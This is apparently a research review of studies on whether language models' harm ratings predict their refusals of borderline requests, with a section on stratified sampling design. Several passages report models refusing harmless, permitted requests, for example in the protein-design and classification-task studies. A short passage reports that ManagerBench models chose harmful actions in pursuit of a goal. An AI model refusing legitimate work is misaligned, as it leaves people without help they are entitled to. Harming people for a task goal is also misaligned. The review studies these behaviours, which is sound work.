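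### Comparing the selection rules

The table compares each rule with a random sample from a broad mix of requests. The effects shown are typical, but their size depends on the model and the prompts.

| Selection rule | Selects on | AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join harmful requests to everyday ones | Third variable (source) | Higher | Same or steeper |
| Drop prompts that contradict their labels | Refusal and label together | Higher | Steeper |
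| Collect safe prompts that look dangerous | Third variable (wording) | Lower, unless the model handles them easily | Same or flatter |
| Collect safe prompts that the model refuses | Refusal and label together | Lower | Flatter |
| Pick refused and answered prompts at random | Refusal | Same | Same |
| Keep prompts with middling labels | Third variable (label) | Lower | Same or flatter |
| Keep prompts with middling model ratings | Rating | Lower | Same |
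| Keep prompts with middling or divided human ratings | Third variable (human judgment) | Lower | Same or flatter |
| Keep prompts on which other models disagree | Third variable (other models' behaviour) | Lower | Same or flatter |
| Keep prompts with middling refusal rates | Refusal rate | Lower | Much flatter |

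## Measurements of refusal behaviour near the boundary

Gondil's study of self-predicted refusals seems to come closest to testing harm ratings near the boundary. It mainly found that models predict their own refusals much less accurately there than elsewhere. Part of that drop comes from how the study sorted its prompts, and the analysis made little use of the harm ratings collected.

### A test of self-predicted refusals

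Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and privacy, and assigned each to one of five harm levels. Level 1 contains safe educational questions, level 3 contains borderline requests, and level 5 contains plainly harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Level 3 has 100 requests and the other levels have 50 each. Each request has three wordings, an original and two paraphrases, which makes 900 prompts.

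Gondil tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model gave its forecast, confidence and harm rating in one conversation and responded to the prompt in another. Gondil reports a total of 3,754 prompts, but the numbers in the appendix (900 for each of three models and 1,070 for Llama) add up to 3,770, an unexplained difference of 16.

In this study, d′ measures how well a model's yes/no forecast separates the prompts it refused from those it answered. Over all prompts, d′ was 3.51 for Sonnet 4, 3.29 for Llama, 3.25 for Sonnet 4.5 and 2.40 for GPT-5.2.

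Gondil then grouped the requests by how often the model had refused them. "Safe" requests had a refusal rate of 0–20%, "leaning safe" 20–40%, "leaning harmful" 60–80% and "harmful" 80–100%. d′ ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 in the safe and harmful categories and from 0.5 to 2.1 in the two leaning categories. GPT-5.2's d′ was 1.78 on safe requests and 0.51 on leaning-safe ones. Gondil concludes that sensitivity falls by 40–75% at the boundary.

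Measured accuracy also depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. The main analysis counts partial refusals, such as "I can't do X but can do Y", as refusals. When only full refusals counted, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, and GPT-5.2's fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. An automated classifier labelled the responses. A spot check of 100 examples found full agreement on clearly safe requests, but Gondil acknowledges that the boundary cases still need a formal human check.

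### Why the pooled d′ can exceed every category's

GPT-5.2 has a pooled d′ of 2.40, which is higher than its values for safe requests (1.78) and leaning-safe requests (0.51). An invented example with two groups of 100 prompts shows how this can happen.

| Group | Refused | Hits | Answered | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly answered | 10 | 4 (40%) | 90 | 9 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Mostly refused | 90 | 81 (90%) | 10 | 6 (60%) | 1.0 |
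| Both | 100 | 85 (85%) | 100 | 15 (15%) | 2.1 |

The model predicts refusal far more often in the second group than in the first. Most refused prompts come from the second group and most answered prompts from the first, so pooling raises the hit rate and keeps the false-alarm rate low. Telling the two groups apart therefore increases the pooled d′, just as it increases a pooled AUC.

There is a further reason in Gondil's study, unrelated to the models. Each request has three wordings, so its refusal rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A "safe" request is therefore one that the model never refused, so the safe category has no refusals to predict and no real hit rate. The log-linear correction turns 0 out of 0 into 0.5 out of 1, a hit rate of 50%. Because z(0.5) is 0, d′ then depends only on the false-alarm rate. GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted refusal for 3.6% of the prompts in this category, and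 −z(0.036) is about 1.8, which matches the published d′ of 1.78.

The harmful category has the opposite problem, because it contains no answered prompts. Sonnet 4 correctly forecast all its refusals there. Its d′ is finite only because of the correction, and would be higher if the category had more prompts.

The values for clear cases therefore depend only on the model's error rate for a single outcome. They don't measure how well it distinguishes two outcomes, so the two figures in GPT-5.2's fall from 1.78 to 0.51 measure different things.

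### What the boundary categories measure

Both outcomes occur in the leaning categories, but in fixed proportions. The model refused each leaning-safe request in exactly one of its three wordings and each leaning-harmful request in exactly two. A forecaster given only the exact refusal rate of each request would still have a d′ of 0 within each category, because all the requests in a category have the same rate.

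To do better, a model has to predict which wordings of a request it will refuse. This is a much narrower task than knowing which requests are near the boundary, and random variation in the responses limits how well any model can do it. Part of the drop in d′ therefore comes from selecting prompts by their refusal rate, as it would in any study that selects them this way.

The last row of the table gives the accuracy of a rule that makes the same forecast for every prompt in a category. This rule is already accurate enough to leave little room for improvement.

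| Model | Safe | Leaning safe | Leaning harmful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| Constant forecast | 100% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 did about as well as the constant forecast in the leaning categories. The two Claude models beat the constant forecast by 8 to 12 percentage points, so they could apparently predict, to some extent, which wordings they would refuse. GPT-5.2's accuracies also match what 48 requests refused once in three and 27 refused twice would produce, which add up to the 75 boundary requests that Gondil reports for it.

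Llama's results are harder to interpret because it received extra wordings, which meant its refusal rates could take other values, and because its figures are inconsistent. Its pooled d′ and its criterion of −0.86 (a measure of how strongly it leans towards forecasting refusal) imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%. But its forecasts were wrong for 31% of safe prompts, where nearly every error must be a false alarm, and for 44% of leaning-safe ones.

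Gondil also takes the fact that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60% as a sign that models are rarely undecided, but three wordings can't produce a rate in that range. The one exception, a question to Sonnet 4.5 about explosives, must have had an even number of responses. A request that a model refuses exactly half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting the same result on all three wordings, and would then count as a clear case. Larsen's twenty runs per prompt, which often produced mixed labels, are better evidence of how often models are undecided.

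Filtering by confidence is another way to remove difficult prompts. When Gondil kept only the forecasts with the highest confidence, accuracy rose from 95.7% to 98.3% for Sonnet 4.5, with 85% of the prompts remaining. The filter is useful if people handle the other 15%, but it doesn't make Sonnet 4.5 better at forecasting. For GPT-5.2, the same filter raised accuracy only from 88.9% to 89.8%, because 80% of its errors had the highest confidence.

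### A borderline level with almost no refusals

The five harm levels could have provided a band that didn't depend on the refusals. Level 3 was meant to be borderline, but Gondil reports that the model refused only 0.3% of the 300 prompts at that level (one prompt), compared with 57% of those at level 4, "likely harmful".

These two percentages probably describe only Sonnet 4, because they fit its other results. They can't describe GPT-5.2, because its d′ and error counts imply about 360 refusals and levels 4 and 5 together contain only 300 prompts. It must have refused at least 60 or so prompts at lower levels.

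Sonnet 4's forecasts were wrong for 20.7% of level 4 prompts and 9.0% of level 3 prompts. The higher error rate at level 4 is to be expected, though Gondil calls it surprising, because that is where the model's behaviour varied. The model refused almost no level 3 prompts, so nearly all the errors there must have been forecasts of refusals that didn't happen. Gondil's label had put the borderline band in the wrong place for this model.

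The harm ratings appear in only one published result. They were the strongest predictor of forecasting errors, with a correlation of 0.27, meaning the models' forecasts tended to be wrong more often for requests they rated as more harmful. Gondil suggests that the models recognise such requests as harmful but have a higher threshold for refusing than they expect. The correlation doesn't show whether refused requests had higher ratings than answered ones, and the paper gives no AUC for the ratings.

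The model wrote its forecast, then its confidence, then the harm rating, all in one reply. After forecasting a refusal, it might give a high rating to be consistent, and using an AUC wouldn't fix this. A cleaner test would ask for the rating alone.

### Refusals by biological risk tier

A second study has a better-controlled set of prompts but no ratings. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. The researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company. The prompts form 47 matched triples, in which the task stays the same and the target protein changes:

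- Benign prompts concern a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- Borderline prompts concern a protein from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens.
- Dual-use prompts concern a toxin, or a protein from an organism that requires the highest containment or that the US government tightly controls.

The matching excludes the easiest comparisons, such as between a question about the weather and a request for help with a crime. Each model answered each prompt five times, and a panel of three other models classified most of the responses.

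On average, refusals rose with risk, from 20.0% of benign prompts to 33.6% of borderline and 41.8% of dual-use ones. Individual models varied much more. The last column of the table gives the AUC, calculated from the published rates, for predicting refusals using the tier as a three-point harm rating.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | AUC of the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.58 |
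| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0.76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.85 |

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly every prompt, so a prompt's tier does little to predict whether the model will refuse it. GPT-5.5 refused borderline prompts slightly less often than benign ones, and Weidener and colleagues traced this to four kinds of design task.

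Most models also refused either nearly all of the borderline tier or little of it. Four Claude models and Kimi K2.6 refused more than 90%, twelve models refused less than 16%, and only GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 refused between 20% and 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the benign tier was more uncertain than the borderline tier. Which prompts are uncertain can also change between versions of a model. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, 23 prompts changed from mostly answered to mostly refused, 21 of them benign, and none changed in the other direction.

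Refusals also varied widely within a tier. On benign prompts, the four Claude models together refused 10% of tasks about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of tasks about designing an enzyme. The tier can't predict such differences, because all these prompts are in the same tier. A harm rating might predict them, but Weidener and colleagues assigned the tiers by rule from public databases and didn't ask any model for a rating.

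They also suspect that many of the Claude refusals came from a policy filter in Anthropic's service instead of case-by-case reasoning by the model. Of 2,223 refusals, 99.8% cited safety policy. If a filter blocks a prompt before the model responds, the model's assessment doesn't affect the outcome. Its harm rating could still predict the refusal, but only because the model and the filter react to similar features of the prompt.

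### Replacing dual-use prompts with plainly dangerous ones

Weidener and colleagues' main score is Youden's J, the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. J measures how well refusals indicate risk, whereas the AUC in the table measures how well risk predicts refusals, and the two can differ considerably. Opus 4.7 has a low J of 0.23 because it refuses most benign prompts, but the risk tier still predicts its refusals fairly well because almost everything it answers is benign.

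The study also includes 15 prompts with an explicitly harmful aim, which any well-behaved model should refuse. Weidener and colleagues recalculated J with these in place of the dual-use prompts. The benign prompts stayed the same, so the two scores show the effect of replacing a difficult comparison with an easy one.

| Model | J with dual-use prompts | J with plainly dangerous prompts |
|---|---|---|
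| Grok 4.20 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| GLM-5 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.06 | 0.89 |

The score rose for 13 of the 19 models, stayed the same for five and fell for one. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview moved from eighth place to second, although it refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts. These results are evidence that the choice of dangerous prompts can greatly change a refusal score, but they don't test harm ratings.

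Models do not always refuse plainly dangerous prompts more often than dual-use ones. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% of the dual-use prompts but only 11% of those with an explicitly harmful aim. The scoring method may explain a little of the difference, because a keyword rule classified the responses to the 15 dangerous prompts. On a sample of 150 other responses, the rule agreed with the panel 97.3% of the time, and its only errors were missed refusals.

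Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version of J, which they consider harder and more relevant to biosecurity. Applied Scientific Intelligence's live leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, ranks 22 models by the other version and labels it the paper's headline metric. Nemotron 3 Ultra ranks second with a J of 0.93, and it refused 18% of dual-use prompts.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

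Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal from the hidden states of three open models, without asking the models anything. Hidden states are the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads a text. They averaged the states at the end of harmful instructions and did the same for harmless ones. An instruction's harmfulness score is its similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the harmless average. The refusal score is calculated the same way, but from refused and accepted instructions and at a slightly later position, just before the model starts its response.

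Zhao and colleagues plotted harmfulness scores against refusal scores for Llama 2 and describe the correlation as relatively strong, but they don't give a coefficient. The scores agreed for harmless instructions that the model answered and harmful ones that it refused. These two groups are clear cases, and any two scores that both separate them will correlate when the groups are combined. The plot therefore can't establish that a more harmful instruction within either group produces a stronger refusal signal.

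The harmless prompts that the model refused, which came from XSTest, had high refusal scores but low harmfulness scores, as if the model had refused them without representing them as harmful. Many of the harmful prompts that it answered still had positive harmfulness scores.

Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness score to detect harmful prompts, counting any prompt with a negative score as harmless. The table shows how often this classification matched the prompt's label.

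| Model | Harmless prompts that the model refused | Harmful prompts that the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The divergence is clear for needless refusals in all three models. For harmful prompts that the model answered, it is clear only in Llama 2. In the other two, the harmfulness score was negative for over 40% of these prompts, which is consistent with the models answering them.

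If a model's stated harm ratings followed its internal harmfulness score, they would predict needless refusals poorly, because the refused prompts would have low ratings. But a stated rating may differ from a score computed from the model's hidden states, and Zhao and colleagues didn't compare stated ratings with refusals. They also chose these prompts because the label and the model's behaviour conflicted. The results therefore describe the cases where harmfulness and refusal are most likely not to match, and don't show how common those cases are among borderline prompts.

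### Comparing models on different prompts

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, by Gupta and Tanwisuth, gives d′ values for 13 models, including some of the newest. Here d′ measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, as labelled in HarmBench and XSTest. The models don't make forecasts or rate harm in this study, so the values aren't comparable with Gondil's.

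The refusal measurements are only loosely comparable with each other. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each of the ten open models on all 850 requests from the two benchmarks. To save money, they tested the three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests, all from XSTest.

| Model | Requests | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28–30 | 4.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28–30 | 3.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 850 | 3.02 |
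| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28–30 | 2.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 850 | 2.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 850 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 850 | 0.98 |

The paper also gives an AUC for each model, ranging from 0.756 to 0.998. These values are calculated from d′ with the usual normal-curve formula, so they add no information beyond d′.

The appendix includes a check on 28 XSTest requests that all 13 models had received. The absolute d′ values changed, and Gupta and Tanwisuth conclude that comparisons between models depend partly on which requests the test includes. Their main finding still held, with different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) changing a model's general willingness to refuse more than its d′. The check supports the claim in the title but not the ranking of models. The appendix doesn't list each model's d′ on the shared requests.

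Only eight of the 28 shared requests are unsafe, so a single request can have a large effect on d′. For each type of system prompt, the study pools responses under nine prompts, which gives 72 responses to unsafe requests. A model that refused all 72 would have a corrected hit rate of 99.3%, while one that always answered one unsafe request and always refused the other seven would have 87.0%. With equal false-alarm rates, their d′ values would differ by about 1.3, more than the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra in the table. Repeating each request under nine system prompts improves the estimate for that request, but the sample still contains only eight unsafe requests.

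The response labels are also uncertain. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigned them from the response alone. One person independently labelled 105 of the frontier models' responses and agreed with the automated labels on 69%. Most of the disagreements were over responses that gave limited help and offered a safe alternative. The d′ calculation counts these as non-refusals, so relabelling one as a refusal changes the result. Such partial answers may be especially common near the boundary.

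### No direct test found

Searches of recent preprints found no study that reports a within-band AUC or slope for harm or benefit ratings collected separately from the model's answers. The searches weren't exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

*ManagerBench* (2025) compared language models' judgments of harm with their choices. The models chose between actions that served an operational goal and less harmful alternatives, and separately rated which of two options was more harmful on a seven-point scale. Their average ratings were close to those of human raters, yet many of the models still chose harmful actions. This suggests that those models could recognise harm without avoiding it. However, agreement between averages doesn't show whether a model was less likely to choose the actions it rated as more harmful. The choices also concerned the model's own actions in pursuit of a goal, as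 in the study by Chen and colleagues, and not refusals of users' requests.

Gondil's data could already support a rough test. The model that refused 57% of level 4 prompts refused about 85 and answered about 65, and each prompt has a harm rating. If the AUC were 0.7, Hanley and McNeil's formula would give a standard error of about 0.04, or closer to 0.07 if the three wordings of a request carried no more information than one. Either would be small enough to distinguish 0.7 from chance. The main obstacle could be the five-point scale, because ties would pull the AUC towards 0.5 if the model rated most of the prompts labelled "likely harmful" as 4.

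## Limits on predicting refusals among borderline prompts

A low AUC within the borderline band doesn't always count against the harm ratings. The model may refuse partly at random, the ratings may be too coarse or noisy, the coding may hide partial answers, or the model may refuse for reasons other than harm. A researcher can test for each of these. (Comparing slopes tests another explanation, the narrow range of harm levels.)

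### Random refusals

Suppose a model refuses one borderline prompt 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If a researcher runs each prompt once, the model will refuse only the first prompt in 36% of cases and only the second in 16%. A rating that correctly puts the first prompt above the second will look wrong in 16 of every 52 cases where the model refuses just one of them.

The same reasoning gives the highest AUC that any rating could reach. Take two random prompts with refusal probabilities p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is higher, and suppose the rating orders them correctly. With one response to each prompt:

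- The rating looks right if the model refuses only the first prompt, which has probability p₁(1 − p₂).
- It looks wrong if the model refuses only the second, which has probability p₂(1 − p₁).

The difference between these probabilities is p₁ − p₂. Their sum, averaged over all pairs, is 2m(1 − m), where m is the average refusal probability. The AUC is the share of right pairs among the right and wrong ones, so

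highest AUC = ½ + (average gap between p₁ and p₂) / (4m(1 − m))

If the refusal probabilities are spread evenly from 0.5 − h to 0.5 + h, then m is ½ and the denominator is 1. The average gap between two random points on a line is a third of its length, which here is 2h/3. Therefore

highest AUC = 0.5 + 2h/3

The table also shows how often two responses to the same prompt would get the same label.

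| Refusal probabilities | Two responses agree | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Evenly spread, 40–60% | 51% | 0.57 |
| Evenly spread, 20–80% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Evenly spread, 0–100% | 67% | 0.83 |
| Half 0%, half 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Medical risk scores have the same limit. Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores were exactly right. The AUC was 0.83 when the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 0.67 when they followed a bell curve, and 0.93 when most were near 0 or 100%. Many researchers would call 0.67 mediocre, but no score could have done better for those people.

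Similarly, if Model A from the slope comparison is equally likely to refuse any two prompts with the same rating, its within-band AUC of about 0.71 is the highest possible.

Model B refused half the prompts at every rating. It might refuse each of the 48 borderline prompts half the time, in which case nothing could predict its refusals better than chance. Or it might always refuse 24 of them and always answer the other 24. A perfect predictor would then have an AUC of 1, and the ratings' AUC of 0.5 would be due entirely to the ratings, not to randomness in the model's responses. One response per prompt can't distinguish these cases, but a second response to each prompt can, because the two responses would agree half the time in the first case and always in the second.

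### How many responses it takes

Sampling more responses per prompt removes the ceiling, because each prompt's measured refusal rate gets closer to its true probability. The researcher can then correlate the ratings with these rates instead of with single outcomes. But a few responses are not enough. If a prompt's true refusal rate is p, the standard error of a rate measured from n responses is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.22 for five responses when p is 0.5. A prompt that the model refuses twice in five attempts could have a true rate anywhere between about 5% and 85%.

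The next table gives the highest correlation a rating could have with the measured refusal rate, even if it matched every prompt's true refusal probability exactly.

| Refusal probabilities | 1 response | 5 responses | 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 20–80% | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 0–100% | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

It isn't clear which row is closest to a real borderline band. In Larsen's tests, 7% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, had no label that covered at least 16 of the 20 responses. This suggests most refusals are predictable in principle. However, all the prompts were harmful and the models refused most of them, so many were probably clear cases. Copyright requests, which are closer to borderline, got by far the least consistent responses. Gondil's three wordings per request are too few to settle the question.

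Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, makes responses more consistent but changes what the researcher measures. A single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. But at temperature 0, the model may always refuse a prompt that it would refuse 55% of the time in normal use, so prompts with only slightly different refusal probabilities can look very different.

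Some of the apparent randomness also comes from the labelling. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 of Larsen's prompts, but the language model that labelled them assigned mixed labels for nine of those prompts. For Llama, this happened with only one prompt out of 643. Relabelling the same responses shows how inconsistent the labels are.

### Coarse or noisy ratings

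A model may rate most borderline prompts 3 on a five-point scale. Suppose it refuses 24 prompts, 20 rated 3 and four rated 4, and answers another 24, 20 rated 3 and four rated 2. No answered prompt has a higher rating than a refused one, but the ratings tie in 400 of the 576 pairs of a refused and an answered prompt, so the AUC is only 0.65.

To detect this, a researcher can report the share of tied pairs and the AUC for the untied ones. In this example, 69% of pairs are tied and the AUC for the rest is 1. A high AUC on the untied pairs is a reason to repeat the test with a finer scale, but that won't necessarily improve the result. The model may have no finer judgment to report, or it may rate most borderline prompts 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

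The scale can be fairly coarse. When van Dalen rounded the risk scores to the nearest 10%, the AUC hardly changed. The number of different ratings the model uses within the band is what matters.

Noise is a separate problem. A model may rate a prompt 4 in one conversation and 6 in the next. The correlation between two sets of ratings of the same prompts estimates their reliability. The researcher has to calculate it within the band, because clear cases inflate reliability just as they inflate the AUC. In the earlier example of noisy ratings, the reliability is 0.94 for the whole set but 0.5 for the band.

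If r is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging four ratings would raise the reliability within the band from 0.5 to 0.8. If the ratings are already reliable there, rating noise doesn't explain a low AUC.

Random refusals limit how high the correlation can be, and noise in the ratings lowers that limit further. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the highest possible correlation is multiplied by √0.5, or about 0.71. For refusal probabilities of 20–80% and one response per prompt, it would fall from 0.35 to about 0.25. A study could therefore find a correlation of 0.25 even if the model's underlying assessment of harm matched its refusal probabilities perfectly.

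At temperature 0, a model may give nearly the same rating every time, even if a small change to the rating question would have produced a different one. Varying the wording of the question is therefore a better test of stability than repeating it. Even ratings that agree across wordings may be wrong, since a model can misjudge the same prompt in the same way each time.

### Partial answers

Many studies sort responses into refusals and answers, so they have to count each partial answer as one or the other. This choice does not always affect the AUC. If a model fully answers the prompts rated 4, partly answers those rated 5 and refuses those rated 6, the AUC is 1 either way.

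Inconsistent labels make refusals harder to predict. Larsen had two language models label about 35,000 responses as refusals, partial answers or full answers, and the two agreed on 89%. The largest group of disagreements was 1,580 responses that one model labelled refusals and the other labelled partial answers. Across the four models tested, an average of 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels. This fell to 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals, so more than half of the mixed prompts had only refusals and partial answers. Labelling a few hundred responses by hand would show whether the borderline band has a similar problem.

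A model may also give partial answers to many borderline prompts because its developer trained it to. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can. Its example is a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to either comply or refuse, answered the question in full but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

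The training first teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then rewards each response by the formula

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A clearly dangerous answer has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it earns little. Suggesting a useful alternative counts as helpful, which gives the model a reason to offer something even when it can't answer the question.

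OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A language model graded the safe responses for helpfulness from 1 (no value, such as a hard refusal) to 4 (a full answer). In a controlled comparison, the training raised the average grade by more than a point for malicious prompts and by less for dual-use prompts, which are closer to borderline.

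With a model like this, a higher harm rating might predict a less detailed answer but not a refusal. A researcher who counted only refusals might find an AUC near 0.5, or too few refusals to calculate one. To check, the researcher can grade how much help each response gives and compare pairs of prompts that received different amounts. The AUC is then the share of those pairs in which the model helped less with the higher-rated prompt, counting tied ratings as half.

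OpenAI's scale would need changes for this purpose, because a refusal with a concrete alternative can score 3, the same as a partial answer. Such refusals are common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts. Only 4% of responses did part of what the user asked, but 39% of refusals included substantial help with something safer. A study that counted this help as a partial answer would report far fewer refusals.

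### Refusals for reasons other than harm

A model can judge harm well and still refuse for other reasons. In that case, the harm ratings predict its refusals poorly, but the low AUC isn't evidence that the ratings are inaccurate.

The reasons models give for refusing don't establish that harm caused the refusals, because a stated reason may not be the real cause and an illegal act isn't always harmful. In the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, models cited harm, illegality or some other moral objection in 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, and cited their own policies in most of the rest.

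In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help breaking rules that don't deserve obedience. Some rules were unjust or absurd, some were applied unfairly, and some came from a body with no authority to make them. Others were sound, but the user had a good reason to break them. A language model wrote the 1,290 cases, which also included a control group of fair rules.

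The models helped in 24.6% of cases where the user had good reason to break the rule, and in 4.2% of the control cases. Many requests involved knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get around a security system. When they didn't, the models helped about 40% of the time and declined or deflected the rest. They often declined even after discussing whether the rule deserved to be followed.

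Rule-breaking may therefore make a model refuse even when little harm would result. The study can't show how much this would lower the AUC, because it collected no harm ratings and a model might rate rule-breaking itself as harmful. Ordinary concern about harm may also explain some of the refusals. A language model labelled the responses, and by its labels about 70% of the responses that didn't help mentioned a harm separate from the broken rule. Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high.

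Models also refuse tasks that involve almost no harm. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small and medium-sized open models on three harmless classification tasks, usually asking them to answer from the point of view of a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman. On average, the models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, 5.6% of requests to rate politeness, and 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Refusal rates on the offensiveness task ranged from 0% to 87% across models.

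Model choice had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Pooling several models can lower the AUC, because a strict model and a lenient one may give a prompt the same rating but respond differently. Calculating the AUC separately for each model avoids this.

The small effect of wording may not hold for borderline prompts. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tried nine versions of each instruction, which differed only in phrasing and in how firmly they demanded an answer. But the rewording that made o3 refuse the pyrotechnics question also made the user's purpose sound more suspicious.

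A researcher can test for such causes by writing pairs of borderline prompts that ask for the same information but differ in one feature, such as the persona or whether the request breaks a rule. The model then rates and answers both versions several times. If the refusal rate changes and the harm rating doesn't, the feature affects refusals in a way that the ratings don't capture. Adding the feature to the regression as a separate predictor shows how much of the remaining variation it explains.

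## Sampling by harm level and testing within the borderline band

A study can test harm ratings on borderline prompts and still estimate how well they would predict refusals on an ordinary mix of requests. One design that does both has seven steps:

1. State the question and the kind of requests it concerns.
2. Fix the strata before seeing any of the model's ratings or refusals.
3. Put most of the prompts in the borderline band.
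4. Match prompts on topic and wording.
5. Collect several ratings and several responses for each prompt, in separate conversations.
6. Analyse each stratum separately.
7. Reweight the results to a named target mix, meaning stated shares of harmless, borderline and dangerous prompts.

### Fixing the strata in advance

A researcher who defines the strata after seeing the results can move prompts between them until the ratings look good. Weidener and colleagues avoided this by freezing their prompts before running any model.

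A band fixed in advance can still miss the harm levels where answers and refusals are both common, as in Gondil's study. Its borderline level had a refusal rate of 0.3%, so a researcher would need about 33,000 prompts at that level to collect 100 refusals. The next level had a refusal rate of 57%, so about 230 prompts would give roughly 100 answers and 130 refusals.

A small pilot can catch the problem. If the model answers all 20 prompts in a trial sample from the planned band, its refusal rate there is probably below 14%. The researcher should then move the whole band up the scale of human harm ratings and draw new prompts for the main study. Choosing individual prompts that the model sometimes refused would instead flatten the slope.

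### Dividing the prompts among the strata

Survey statisticians have worked out how to sample some groups more heavily than others without distorting the overall result. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, describes stratified sampling as dividing a population into groups that don't overlap and drawing a separate sample from each. If stratum h contains N_h of the N cases in the population, its weight is W_h = N_h / N, and the estimate of the population average is

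Σ_h W_h × (sample average in stratum h)

The weights undo the oversampling. A stratum that supplies 80% of the sample but only 8% of the population counts for 8% of the estimate. When the population is much larger than the sample, the variance of the estimate is

Σ_h W_h² S_h² / n_h

where S_h is the standard deviation within the stratum and n_h is the number of cases sampled from it.

*Stratified Sampling* (2025), a university lecture, describes four ways to choose n_h:

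- Equal allocation takes the same number from every stratum, which suits comparisons between strata.
- Proportional allocation makes n_h proportional to N_h, so every case has the same weight.
- Neyman allocation makes n_h proportional to N_h × S_h, which gives the most precise overall average for a fixed sample size.
- Optimal allocation also divides by the square root of the cost per case, so it takes fewer cases from expensive strata.

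Cochran gives an example of estimating the total population of 64 large American cities in 1930 from a sample of 24. The 16 largest cities form one stratum and the other 48 the second. The standard error is 2.4 million people for a simple random sample, 1.4 million for proportional allocation and 1.0 million for equal allocation. Equal allocation does well because the populations of the largest cities vary so much that Neyman allocation would also take about 12 cities from each stratum.

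Suppose 90% of the requests to a service are harmless, 8% are borderline and 2% are dangerous, and the model refuses 1%, 50% and 99% of them, respectively. The standard deviation of a yes/no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the refusal rate, so it is 0.5 for borderline requests and about 0.1 for the other two strata. The table shows how 240 prompts are divided among the strata and the resulting standard error of the overall refusal rate.

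| Allocation | Harmless | Borderline | Dangerous | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple random sample) | about 216 | about 19 | about 5 | 1.6 |
| Proportional | 216 | 19 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 80 | 80 | 80 | 1.1 |
| Neyman | 163 | 73 | 4 | 0.8 |

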